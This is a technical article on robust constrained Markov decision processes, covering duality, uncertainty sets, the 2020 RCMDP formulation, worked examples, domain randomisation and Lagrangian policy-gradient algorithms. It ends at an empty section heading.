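# Robust constrained Markov decision processes: keeping behavioural constraints when the transition model is wrong

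## Constraints and uncertain transitions as separate problems, before 2020

A robust constrained Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. The decision-maker seeks as much reward as possible while keeping some cost, such as collisions, energy use or rule violations, under a fixed limit. The limit has to hold even when the model of how the world responds to each action is somewhat wrong. Researchers studied cost limits and model errors separately for decades, starting from the ordinary Markov decision process in both cases, and combined them in 2020.

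### The Markov decision process

Operations researchers developed the Markov decision process (MDP) in the late 1940s and 1950s for problems such as managing an inventory over time. It is now also the standard framework for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour through trial and reward. An MDP has finite sets of states and actions. At each step, the process is in some state $s$, the decision-maker picks an action $a$ and collects a reward $r(s,a)$, and the process moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The table of these probabilities is called the transition kernel. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

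A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it may use everything that has happened so far, and it may randomise. A stationary policy's action probabilities depend only on the current state. A stationary policy is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state.

To compare policies one needs a single number for each, and the usual choice is the expected total discounted reward,

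$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward today. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the process stops at each step, which for $\gamma=0.9$ gives an average life of ten steps. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite: a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)=10$.

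Maximising this number directly over policies looks unpleasant. The probabilities of actions at successive steps multiply one another, so the total is not a concave function of the policy, and a local search has no obvious guarantee. Dynamic programming gets around the difficulty by working with the value $v(s)$ of each state, meaning the best expected total obtainable from there. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

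$$v(s)=\max_{a}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

Value iteration solves this equation by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.9$, at most about half a percent of the original error remains after fifty passes.

The theory also guarantees that some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state, even when compared with policies that use the full history. Grand-Clément (2026) calls such a policy uniformly optimal in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Once there is a budget, the theory no longer guarantees that an optimal policy can be deterministic or that one policy is optimal from every starting state.

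### Adding a budget

A constrained MDP gives each state and action a cost $c(s,a)$ as well as a reward. If $R(\pi,P)$ and $C(\pi,P)$ are the expected total discounted reward and cost of policy $\pi$ under transition model $P$, the problem is to maximise $R(\pi,P)$ subject to $C(\pi,P)\le b$, where $b$ is the budget. There may be several costs, each with its own budget. Because the budget limits the expected cost, a policy can satisfy the constraint and still overspend on a particular run. Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference for the theory.

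The central tool is the occupancy measure. For a given policy, $\mu(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that the process is expected to visit state $s$ and take action $a$ there:

$$\mu(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

Total reward is then the sum of $\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all pairs, and total cost is the sum of $\mu(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. The reason to work with $\mu$ is that both are linear in it, while neither is concave or convex in the policy.

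Not every table of non-negative numbers is a possible occupancy measure. The time spent in a state has to equal the time flowing into it, so for every state $s'$

$$\sum_a \mu(s',a)=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a),$$

where $p_0(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$. These flow constraints are linear too, and they turn out to be sufficient: as Grand-Clément shows, every non-negative $\mu$ that satisfies them comes from a stationary policy. To recover the policy, one divides $\mu(s,a)$ by the total occupancy of the state $s$. (In a state with no occupancy any action will do, since the process never gets there.) The constrained MDP is therefore a linear program. One maximises a linear reward over the flow constraints plus one more linear inequality for the budget, and standard solvers handle this in polynomial time.

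Suppose there is one state and $\gamma=0.9$, so that total occupancy is 10. The fast action earns 1 per step at a cost of 1, and the slow action earns 0.4 at no cost. The budget for total discounted cost is 3. Always going fast earns 10 but costs 10, which exceeds the budget. Always going slow earns 4 and costs nothing. The linear program puts an occupancy of 3 on fast and 7 on slow, for a reward of $3+2.8=5.8$. The corresponding stationary policy goes fast with probability 0.3 at every step. No deterministic stationary policy within the budget earns more than 4.

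The flow constraints define a polytope (a many-dimensional solid with flat faces) whose corners correspond to deterministic stationary policies. A linear objective always has an optimum at a corner, so an ordinary MDP never needs random actions. The budget cuts through the polytope and creates new corners partway along old edges, between two deterministic policies. With one budget, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions. Each further budget can add one more such choice.

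### The Lagrangian for a single kernel

Instead of solving the linear program, one can price the cost. The Lagrangian is the reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the budget,

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi,P)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi,P)-b\big),$$

and the weight $\lambda\ge 0$ is the multiplier. For a fixed multiplier this is an ordinary MDP with reward $r-\lambda c$, plus the constant $\lambda b$, so the Bellman equation is available again. Maximising over policies gives an upper bound on the constrained optimum, because a policy within budget pays no penalty. One then searches for the multiplier that makes the bound as low as possible.

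In the example, the fast action is better when the multiplier $\lambda$ is below 0.6, and the bound is $10-7\lambda$. Above 0.6, the slow action is better and the bound is $4+3\lambda$. The bound is lowest where the two lines cross, at $\lambda=0.6$, and its value there is 5.8, the same as the optimum of the linear program. Strong duality holds when the lowest bound equals the true optimum, as it does here. Any difference between the two is the duality gap.

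There is no gap here because the policies form a convex set when plotted by total cost and total reward. The set is convex because both totals are linear in the occupancy measure, and the possible occupancy measures form a convex set. A straight line can then touch the plotted set from above at the best point within the budget, and the slope of that line is the right multiplier. In the example, the plotted set is the segment from cost 0 and reward 4 to cost 10 and reward 10, which has slope 0.6.

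The theorem is usually stated with Slater's condition, which requires that some policy stay strictly under the budget. Without it, the touching line might be vertical, which would correspond to an infinite multiplier. A finite linear program doesn't need this condition as long as some policy is feasible, but the condition is still useful there because it bounds the multiplier. If a policy earns $R_0$ and has slack $\delta$ below the budget, the best multiplier is at most $(R^*-R_0)/\delta$, where $R^*$ is the constrained optimum. An algorithm searching for the multiplier can therefore ignore larger values. Always going slow earns 4 with slack 3, so the bound is $(5.8-4)/3=0.6$, which in this example is exact.

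At the correct multiplier, both actions are worth 0.4 per step after the penalty, so every mixture of them maximises the Lagrangian. Value iteration may therefore return the policy that always goes fast, which exceeds the budget by 7. The multiplier gives the optimal value, but finding a policy that attains it requires a further step, such as averaging over the policies found while solving for the multiplier.

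### Transition probabilities that may be wrong

Everything so far assumes a known kernel. In applications the kernel is estimated from data or built into a simulator, and small errors in it can compound over a long run. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it fails for good, and $\gamma=0.99$. If the estimated probability that it keeps working is 0.99 per step, its expected discounted total is about 50. If the true probability is 0.98, the total is about 34, a third less than estimated.

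The robust MDP replaces the single kernel with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, a set of kernels against which the policy must hold up. It typically surrounds a nominal model, the single kernel taken as the best estimate. A radius sets how far, in a stated distance, a kernel in the set may lie from that estimate. The aim is the policy with the highest worst-case value:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;R(\pi,P).$$

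If the uncertainty set contains the true transition kernel with probability 95%, the chosen policy earns at least its computed worst-case value with probability at least 95%. In practice, much therefore depends on how the set's radius is chosen from data.

The idea goes back at least to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, gave the model its modern form in 2005, and Wolfram Wiesemann and colleagues extended it in 2013. The assumption that makes it workable is rectangularity. In the 2005 version the worst probabilities for each state-action pair can come from that pair's own set, whatever happens at the other pairs. The robust Bellman equation is then

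$$v(s)=\max_{a}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of allowed next-state distributions for that pair. The only change from the ordinary equation is the inner minimum. Each pass still shrinks the error by at least the factor $\gamma$, value iteration still converges, and a deterministic stationary policy is still optimal from every starting state.

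To see what the inner minimum does, suppose an action has three possible next states, with values 10, 4 and 0 and nominal probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The nominal mean is $7+0.8+0=7.8$.

One common uncertainty set is an L1 ball, which contains every distribution whose absolute differences from the nominal one, summed over next states, total no more than the radius. With a radius of 0.2, the worst distribution is the nominal one with 0.1 of probability moved from the best next state to the worst, since the move counts once where probability leaves and once where it arrives. The probabilities become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the mean falls to 6.8. If the radius is large enough to empty the best state, further probability comes from the second best. Computing the inner minimum therefore requires little more than sorting the next states by value.

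With a contamination set, the next state instead follows the nominal model with probability 90% and some arbitrary distribution with probability 10%. The worst arbitrary distribution puts all its probability on the state with value 0, so the worst-case expected value is $0.9\times 7.8+0.1\times 0=7.02$. This can be calculated from the nominal mean and the lowest value, without any optimisation. Because the lowest value here is zero, 10% contamination has the same effect as multiplying the discount factor by 0.9.

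Replacing 10% of a distribution moves it by at most 0.2 in L1 distance, so the contamination set lies inside the L1 ball and its worst-case value is never lower than the ball's. The choice of set can still change a decision, so calling a policy "robust" means little without naming the set. Suppose a second action has the same immediate reward and always leads to a state worth 7, under every model. The first action is better under the nominal model, 7.8 to 7, and barely better in the worst case over the contamination set, 7.02 to 7. In the worst case over the L1 ball, the second action is better, 7 to 6.8.

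Both sets can also allow transitions that have zero probability under the nominal model, unless the modeller excludes them. Other choices include intervals around each individual probability and sets based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another.

### Sets that link the actions in a state

Wiesemann and colleagues studied a looser version. The worst kernel can still be chosen independently for each state, but the distributions for different actions in the same state may depend on one another. This is useful when one unknown quantity affects several actions, and it makes the worst case less pessimistic because fewer combinations are possible. An optimal policy may again need to choose actions at random, as it may under a budget, but for a different reason.

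An example from Grand-Clément shows why. From a start state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad state otherwise. Action 2 reverses these probabilities. The reward is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state, and both lead back to the start. Suppose $p$ can be anything between 0 and 1. A policy that always takes the same action has a worst-case value of zero, because action 1 never reaches the good state when $p=0$ and action 2 never reaches it when $p=1$. Choosing the action by tossing a fair coin reaches the good state half the time whatever $p$ is. With $\gamma=0.9$, this policy has a value of about 2.37, and no policy can guarantee more because every policy has this value at $p=0.5$.

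Suppose instead that $p$ can only be 0 or 1. A policy with memory can toss the coin once, see which state comes up, and from then on take the action that leads to the good state. Its worst-case value is about 4.29, while that of the best stationary policy is still 2.37. So stationary policies suffice for these state-by-state sets only if they are convex, meaning that each set contains every average of its members. When each state-action pair has its own set, convexity is not needed.

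The memory helps only because the kernel stays fixed throughout the run. If $p$ could switch between 0 and 1 at every step, the first observation would not help predict later ones, and the guarantee would return to 2.37. The literature covers both fixed and time-varying kernels, which are in general different problems.

For rectangular convex sets, the distinction disappears. Under rectangularity, finding the worst kernel for a given stationary policy is itself an MDP, which Grand-Clément calls the adversarial MDP. The "action" in each state is a choice of transition probabilities, and the reward is the original reward with its sign reversed. Changing actions over time brings no gain in an ordinary MDP, so a kernel that varies over time can lower a stationary policy's value no further than a fixed one can. Since some stationary policy is optimal for the robust problem, the two versions have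 the same worst-case value.

### What happens without rectangularity

Rectangularity is often a poor description of the actual uncertainty. If the unknown is how slippery a floor is, a single number applies in every state, but a rectangular set allows the floor to be slippery in exactly the states where slipping does harm and dry in the states where grip does harm. The policy then guards against conditions that cannot occur together. A natural alternative is a set that links the transitions across states.

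For general uncertainty sets, Grand-Clément shows that even computing the worst-case value of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. An efficient method for it would therefore give efficient methods for a huge class of problems widely believed to have none. The proof, adapted from work by Joel Goh and coauthors, uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a network of one-way links has a round trip that visits every node exactly once.

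The question of whether a network has a round trip that visits every node exactly once can be written as a worst-case evaluation problem. Each node becomes a state with a single available action, and each visit to the starting node gives a reward of 1. The uncertainty set contains every kernel that uses only the existing links and under which the probabilities flowing into each node also sum to one. Because of this last condition, the transition probabilities of different states cannot be chosen independently. The worst kernel keeps the process away from the starting node as long as possible. In a network of $n$ nodes, the worst-case value can fall to $1/(1-\gamma^{n})$ only if the process returns exactly every $n$ steps, which is possible only if a full round trip exists. Computing the worst case would therefore answer the question about the network. The uncertainty set is a convex polytope,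 so convexity alone does not make the worst case easy to compute.

There is little room to weaken rectangularity and still use dynamic programming. For a compact convex set of transition kernels, Grand-Clément proves that the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor only if the worst kernel can be chosen independently for each state. Some non-rectangular sets remain tractable if the rewards are restricted, but the method then depends on the rewards as well as the set.

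Even rectangular problems are harder to solve exactly than the success of value iteration suggests. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, studies uncertainty sets described by linear inequalities and the problem of deciding whether some policy has a worst-case value above a given threshold. When each state-action pair has its own set, evaluating a deterministic stationary policy takes polynomial time, and the threshold problem is in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. If the discount factor is fixed in advance, a robust form of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, runs in polynomial time. If the discount factor is part of the input, a polynomial-time algorithm would also settle whether parity games, a long-studied kind of two-player game on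 a graph, have one. For sets that link the actions in a state, the upper bound is PSPACE, a larger class that limits memory rather than time. These results concern exact answers when the discount factor can be arbitrarily close to 1. Value iteration is still just as good for finding approximate answers, which are mostly what users of robust MDPs want.

### Why neither tool survives the combination

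By the late 2010s, linear programming was a good method for constrained MDPs, and the robust Bellman equation was a good method for MDPs with uncertain transition kernels. Neither method works on the combined problem, and they fail for different reasons.

Dynamic programming fails because the budget covers the whole run, while the Bellman equation picks the best action in each state without regard to how the process got there or how much of the budget it will use in other branches. Suppose two starting points lead to the same state, but the route from the first has already used 2 of a budget of 3 and the route from the second has used nothing. The right action in the shared state depends on the starting point, so no single table of state values can give the right action.

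With one kernel the multiplier repairs this, because it merges reward and cost into the single reward $r-\lambda c$. With many kernels the merger breaks down. The kernel that gives the lowest reward and the kernel that gives the highest cost may be different ones, and the constrained problem has to allow for both. Applying the robust Bellman equation to $r-\lambda c$ forces one kernel to serve for both at once. In symbols,

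$$\min_{P}R(\pi,P)-\lambda\max_{P}C(\pi,P)\;\le\;\min_{P}\big[R(\pi,P)-\lambda C(\pi,P)\big],$$

and the inequality can be strict. The equation still returns an answer, but for a more lenient problem than the one posed.

The linear program fails when the kernel is uncertain because the transition probabilities appear in the flow constraints. A policy has a different occupancy measure under each kernel in the set, and all of these measures must come from the same policy. Expressing that requirement involves products of unknowns, so the problem is no longer linear and, in general, not convex. If only the rewards or costs were uncertain, the polytope of occupancy measures would be fixed and the approach would still work.

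When the kernel is uncertain, a mixture of policies cannot always be replaced with a single stationary policy. Suppose that from a start state, action $a$ leads to a state $x$ with probability $p$ and action $b$ leads there with probability $1-p$, and that the episode ends soon after. One policy always plays $a$ and another always plays $b$. A mixed policy picks one of the two with equal probability at the start of each episode and follows it throughout. Among the visits to $x$, the share in which the mixed policy plays $a$ is $p$. If the kernel is known, a stationary policy that tosses a fair coin at the start and plays $a$ in $x$ with probability $p$ has the same occupancy measure. If the kernel is uncertain, the stationary policy would have to play $a$ in $x$ 90% of the time when $p=0.9$ and 10% of the time when $p=0.1$, which no single stationary policy can do. The convexity that guaranteed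 strong duality came from being able to replace any mixture with a stationary policy, and in the combined model strong duality can fail for stationary policies.

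## The combined model of 2020 and the reason for the worst case

The linear program still works for one version of the combined problem, in which the costs are uncertain but the transition kernel is known. Chow, Pavone and colleagues (2015) solved this version for swarms of cheap robots in *Trading Safety Versus Performance*, and already called it a "robust constrained MDP".

Their robots travel over a map drawn as a network. At each junction, a robot picks the next junction and how long to take getting there. Slower journeys are safer, and a robot that fails stops for good. The policy maximises the probability of reaching the target while keeping the expected duration under a deadline. The travel times are uncertain, and each can exceed the intended time by up to 50%, with a cap on the total overrun across the map. Chow and colleagues took the failure probabilities as exact.

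With a known kernel, the expected duration under any given pattern of overruns is linear in the occupancy measure, so the deadline becomes one linear inequality for each corner of the set of possible overruns. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of state-action pairs, but Chow and colleagues used linear programming duality to replace these inequalities with a set whose size is proportional to the number of pairs.

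With a deadline of 237 time units, their robot reached the target with probability 0.985 if there were no overruns and 0.732 if every journey could overrun in full. Allowing up to 1% of the maximum total overrun caused most of this drop, lowering the probability to 0.823, and allowing up to 2.5% lowered it to 0.746. This is probably because a robot uses only a few of the map's links, so an allowance that is small for the whole map can be enough to delay its entire route. Chow and colleagues left uncertain transitions to future research because they expected them to complicate the model significantly.

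### The definition

In October 2020, Russel, Benosman and Van Baar's *Robust Constrained-MDPs* added uncertain transitions to the constrained MDP. They worked at Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratories, and their main motive was sim-to-real transfer, which means training a policy in a simulator and then running it on a physical machine. Simulated training is cheap, and a simulated crash hurts nobody. But every simulator is an approximation, so a policy that only just keeps a cost within budget there may exceed the budget on the machine.

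Russel and colleagues minimise a cost where the convention here is to maximise a reward. With the signs converted, and with room for several costs, the robust constrained MDP (RCMDP) is the problem

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}C_i(\pi,P)\le b_i\;\text{ for every cost } i.$$

A policy is feasible if it satisfies all the constraints. The problem reduces to an ordinary constrained MDP if the uncertainty set contains a single kernel, and to a robust MDP if there are no costs. Russel and colleagues considered stationary policies and rectangular uncertainty sets, with an L1 ball around the estimated next-state distribution of each state-action pair.

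Each minimum or maximum in the definition has its own worst kernel, so the worst cases for the reward and for the various costs may never occur together. Russel and colleagues considered this a little unrealistic, because one real system produces both the reward and the cost. Their algorithm uses a single kernel for both.

I think the definition is right as it stands, though, and the reason is simple.

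The constraint requires the cost to stay within budget under every kernel in the set, so it is enough to check the kernel with the highest cost. The objective is a lower bound on the reward under every kernel in the set. Both guarantees therefore hold for the true kernel if it is in the set. The bound may be lower than the reward under the kernel with the highest cost, but it is still valid.

### Whether the reward should be robust too

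Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues at DeepMind arrived at the same model in the same month, in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020). They had in mind errors from wear and uncalibrated sensors as well as from simulators, so a kernel that is right at first can become wrong later.

They defined two objectives. The first uses the worst case for both reward and cost, as above. The second uses the worst case for the cost only and measures the reward under the nominal model. They recommend the second when model errors are likely to affect the constraint much more than the reward.

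Suppose two policies keep the cost within budget under every kernel. The first earns a reward of 10 under the nominal model and 2 in the worst case, while the second earns 8 and 7. Making both the reward and the constraint robust selects the second policy, and making only the constraint robust selects the first. If the reward is revenue and the nominal model is a decent guess, the first policy may well be better, since the budget already covers the failures that must be avoided. If a very low reward would itself be a failure, as when a robot never finishes its task, the reward needs protection too. In Mankowitz and colleagues' simulated tests, making both robust gave the higher average reward on unseen variants of the robots.

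### A machine with an unreliable pause

A machine that is either running or paused illustrates the effect of considering the worst case. Each running step has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while a paused step has neither. A pause lasts one step, and then the machine runs again. While the machine is running, the policy requests a pause with probability $x$, and the request takes effect with probability $e$. The nominal value of $e$ is 0.5, but the true value could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. The machine starts in the running state, and the discount factor is 0.5.

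Let $V$ be the expected total reward from the running state. A pause is worth $0.5V$, since it earns nothing and leads back to running one step later, so

$$V=1+0.5\big[(1-xe)V+xe\cdot 0.5V\big],\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad V=\frac{2}{1+0.5\,xe}.$$

The same formula gives the total cost, because reward and cost are equal at every step. The budget is $17/9$, or about 1.889. A machine that never pauses has a total cost of 2, so some pausing is necessary, but every extra pause lowers the reward. The best policy therefore requests pauses just often enough to meet the budget.

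| Kernel used to choose the policy | $x$ | Total at $e=0.25$ | Total at $e=0.5$ | Total at $e=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal kernel | 4/17 | 1.943 | 1.889 | 1.838 |
| Separate worst kernels for reward and cost | 8/17 | 1.889 | 1.789 | 1.700 |
| Worst kernel for reward, used for both | 8/51 | 1.962 | 1.925 | 1.889 |

Each total in the table is both the reward and the cost. The nominal policy meets the budget exactly at $e=0.5$ but exceeds it at $e=0.25$, because too few of its requests take effect. The robust policy requests pauses twice as often and stays within budget throughout the range. Its highest cost, 1.889, occurs at $e=0.25$ and its lowest reward, 1.7, at $e=0.75$, so no single value of $e$ produces both.

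The last row shows why the cost needs its own worst kernel. The reward is lowest when pauses work well, and a designer who also checks the cost at that value will conclude that few requests are enough. The resulting policy is robust for the reward, but it pauses less than the nominal policy and exceeds the cost limit by more at $e=0.25$.

If the nominal model is right, the robust policy gives up 0.1 of reward, about 5%, to prevent a possible overspend of about 3%. The RCMDP doesn't ask whether that is a good trade, because it treats the budget as absolute. Making only the constraint robust would select the same policy here, since extra pauses lower the reward at every $e$, but the objective would be 1.789 instead of 1.7. (Small as it is, the machine also has a duality gap.)

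### What the guarantee covers

A feasible policy keeps its average cost within budget under every kernel in the uncertainty set. Grand-Clément describes that set as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data, so the guarantee depends on how well plausibility was judged. At $e=0.2$, just outside the range, the robust policy for the machine has a cost of 1.910, which exceeds the budget.

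Widening the set can leave no feasible policy. Even a policy that requests a pause at every running step exceeds the budget if $e$ is below $2/17$, or about 0.118, so no policy is feasible if the set includes $e = 0.1$. This is useful to know before deployment, because someone then has to repair the pause mechanism, raise the budget or find evidence that such low values of $e$ can't occur.

The guarantee also does not cover individual runs of the machine. A run costs more than 1.889 whenever no pause takes effect in the first three steps. Under the robust policy at $e=0.25$, that happens with probability $(15/17)^3$, or about 69%. The average cost still exactly meets the budget because runs with an early pause cost much less. Even at $e=0.5$, about 45% of runs exceed the budget.

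A budget for an expected total doesn't enforce hard limits on an autonomous car's speed and steering angle, one of Russel and colleagues' examples, because those limits apply at every moment. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven kinds of constraint, including the expected total. Others limit the expected cost at each step, or require the cost to stay under a limit with probability one. Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of the expected total partly to the fact that it has the same mathematical form as the reward, which makes Lagrangian methods convenient.

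The guarantee is also limited to the finished policy. During training, an algorithm may try many policies that exceed the budget before it finds one that doesn't. This is harmless in a simulator. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses a different problem, learning on a real system when the constraints must hold with probability one even during training.

### Rare disasters behind a good average

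A policy can meet an expected-cost budget and still cause rare disasters, because the budget limits only the average. A policy that costs 1 in 95% of episodes and 21 in the other 5% has an average cost of 2. The average can also hide missed deadlines. In one of Chow and colleagues' experiments, failed robots stopped early and brought the average duration down to about 115, below the deadline of 175, even though every successful journey took 200.

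One reply is to choose a cost whose expected total limits the probability of a disaster. If each step in an unsafe state costs 1 and there is no discounting, the expected total cost is the expected number of unsafe steps. The probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed that number. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to connect the two kinds of constraint. A budget of 0.01 therefore keeps the probability of at least one unsafe step at or below 1%, and in an RCMDP this holds under every kernel in the set.

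Discounting weakens the bound, because an unsafe step at time $T$ adds only $\gamma^T$ to the cost. With a budget of $b$, the probability of an unsafe step by time $T$ is then at most $b/\gamma^T$. For $\gamma=0.99$, $T=100$ and $b=0.01$, this guarantees only that the probability is below about 2.7%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a tighter constraint that restores the intended probability bound but makes the policy more cautious.

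Counting unsafe steps can also rule out acceptable policies. A policy that enters an unsafe state in only 0.1% of episodes but then stays there for 100 steps has an expected count of 0.1, ten times the budget. Counting only the first entry avoids this, provided the state records whether an entry has already happened.

Another reply is to constrain the tail of the cost distribution, usually through conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst given fraction of episodes. In the example with costs of 1 and 21, the worst 10% of episodes cost 11 on average, so a CVaR limit would expose the problem. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) reports that two earlier methods with CVaR constraints produced fewer violations than methods that constrain the expected cost.

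Limiting the tail of the cost distribution may be hard without losing most of the reward. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) tested four families of constraints on simulated navigation and locomotion. In the navigation tasks, safe episodes either earned little reward or were too rare to bring down the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. *Saute RL* (2022) is stricter than CVaR, requiring every run to stay within budget with probability one. No policy for the pausing machine can do this, because there is always some chance that three requests in a row will fail.

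A CVaR constraint in a simulator limits the damage from bad luck if the simulator is right, while an RCMDP uses an uncertainty set to limit the average damage if the simulator is wrong. Protecting against both requires limiting the worst-case CVaR over the uncertainty set, which loses the simple Bellman equation that an expected total allows.

### Domain randomisation and the price of caution

The opposite objection is that planning for the worst case is too cautious. It gives full weight to a kernel that may be very unlikely, and guarding against that kernel can lower the policy's reward even when it never occurs. Mankowitz and colleagues found a task in which the robust policies kept the cost far below its limit, and they warned that such solutions may be overly conservative.

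The common alternative in robotics is domain randomisation, which trains a policy across many simulators whose physical properties, such as friction or mass, vary randomly. For a constrained problem, the natural version maximises the average reward over the simulators and keeps the average cost within budget. It needs little change to existing training code, and the simulators can run in parallel.

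On the pausing machine, averaging makes almost no difference. If $e$ is equally likely to be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, the best policy requests a pause with probability 0.2375, barely above the nominal policy's 0.2353. Its cost at $e=0.25$ is 1.942, compared with 1.943 for the nominal policy. The cost is nearly linear in $e$ over this range, so the amount below the limit at 0.75 offsets the amount above it at 0.25.

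Whether that is acceptable depends on what the distribution represents. If a company runs a thousand machines whose pause mechanisms vary in this way, the average over $e$ is the fleet's average cost, and the fleet meets its budget. If there is one machine with a fixed but unknown $e$, its cost may exceed the budget even though the average does not. Russel and colleagues write that domain randomisation offers no guarantees. More exactly, it can guarantee an average over the designer's distribution, but not the cost of the particular system that will run the policy.

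*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which domain randomisation fails even though every simulator is close to reality. The agent starts by choosing between two actions. Either action can lead to a state with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or to a state with no reward or cost. In one numerical version, with a discount factor of 0.9, the first action reaches the costly state with probability 0.6 in every simulator, and the second with probability 0.5. The first action earns more and its expected cost exactly meets the budget of 5.4, so training selects it. In reality the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, so the first action has an expected cost of 6.3 and only the second is within budget.

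All the simulators in this example have the same transition probabilities, so taking the worst case over them would select the same unsafe action as averaging. An uncertainty set protects against this only if it extends beyond the simulators, for example by allowing the probability of reaching the costly state to be 0.1 higher. The advantage of an RCMDP here therefore comes as much from the radius of the uncertainty set as from the worst case.

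Domain randomisation has a similar difficulty, because someone still has to decide which range of conditions is plausible. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes that overly broad randomisation can include scenarios that no policy can solve, which makes training noisier and the resulting policy worse.

SPiDR, proposed by As and colleagues, keeps domain randomisation but adds a penalty to the cost. At each step, several simulators predict the next state, and the penalty grows with the variance of their predictions. Any ordinary constrained algorithm can train the policy, which learns to avoid situations where the predictions differ. The safety proof requires the penalty to exceed the simulators' true error. That error can't be measured without data from the real system, so SPiDR uses the variance instead, which is most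 reliable when the real system is close to the simulated ones.

As and colleagues tested SPiDR in five real-world trials on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a four-legged robot. Policies from ordinary domain randomisation met the constraint in simulation but clearly violated it on both machines, while SPiDR's policies met it on both. On the race car, SPiDR's slower, more cautious policy also earned more reward than the one from ordinary domain randomisation, which often overshot the target.

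## The first algorithms: policy gradients on a Lagrangian

An RCMDP needs a different kind of algorithm from domain randomisation, because the worst kernel depends on the policy, which changes during training. Russel and colleagues proposed one when they defined the RCMDP in 2020, and later methods in this line mostly fix parts of it.

Their algorithm is a policy gradient method. The policy has adjustable parameters $\theta$, for example one number per state-action pair, which a softmax function turns into action probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$. After each simulated episode, the method moves the parameters in the direction

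$$\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,g_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $g_t$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onwards. Actions that large rewards tend to follow become more likely. Averaged over many episodes, this direction is the gradient of the expected total reward, so small steps along it improve the policy. The method works for policies too large for a table, but it can stop at a local optimum.

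### The robust constrained policy gradient

Constraints enter through a Lagrangian with two worst cases:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P)-\lambda\Big(\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}C(\pi,P)-b\Big).$$

With reward maximised and cost kept under a budget, one round of the algorithm goes as follows.

1. For each state-action pair, find the next-state distribution in the uncertainty set that gives the lowest expected value under the current policy.
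2. Simulate an episode in which the next states come from these distributions, and record the rewards and costs.
3. Update the policy as above, with $g_t-\lambda h_t$ in place of $g_t$, where $h_t$ is the discounted cost from step $t$ onwards.
4. Add a small multiple of $h_0-b$ to the multiplier, and reset it to zero if it turns negative. Overspending raises the price of cost, and underspending lowers it.

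The step sizes for the multiplier shrink faster than those for the policy. The multiplier therefore stays almost constant while the policy adapts, and the policy has in effect finished adapting by each multiplier update. The method needs a nominal model and an explicit uncertainty set because it has to generate episodes under transition kernels that the real system may never follow.

The printed pseudocode differs from this. Russel and colleagues write the objective as a cost to minimise, so the worst kernel is the one with the highest expected cost, but their pseudocode selects the kernel with the lowest and then moves the policy towards higher cost. Reading the objective as a reward makes both steps correct but breaks the constraint, because the constraint cost then enters the policy update with a plus sign. The update therefore rewards a policy for exceeding the constraint limit, and the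 multiplier increases that reward each time. The code behind the experiments presumably had consistent signs, since the trained policies achieve sensible returns.

Even with the signs corrected, the four steps use only the worst kernel for the reward. The Lagrangian requires two sets of episodes, one under that kernel and one under the worst kernel for the cost. Russel and colleagues derive the gradient with both kernels and then drop one, leaving the designer to decide whether the reward or the cost matters more. This roughly halves the simulation work.

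On the pausing machine, the multiplier stops rising once the cost at $e=0.75$ is within budget, which is already true for the policy in the last row of the earlier table. The slope is also wrong, so the algorithm overestimates how much pausing helps satisfy the constraint. At the robust optimum, $x=8/17$, pausing a little more lowers the cost 2.4 times as fast at $e=0.75$ as at $e=0.25$.

### The inventory test

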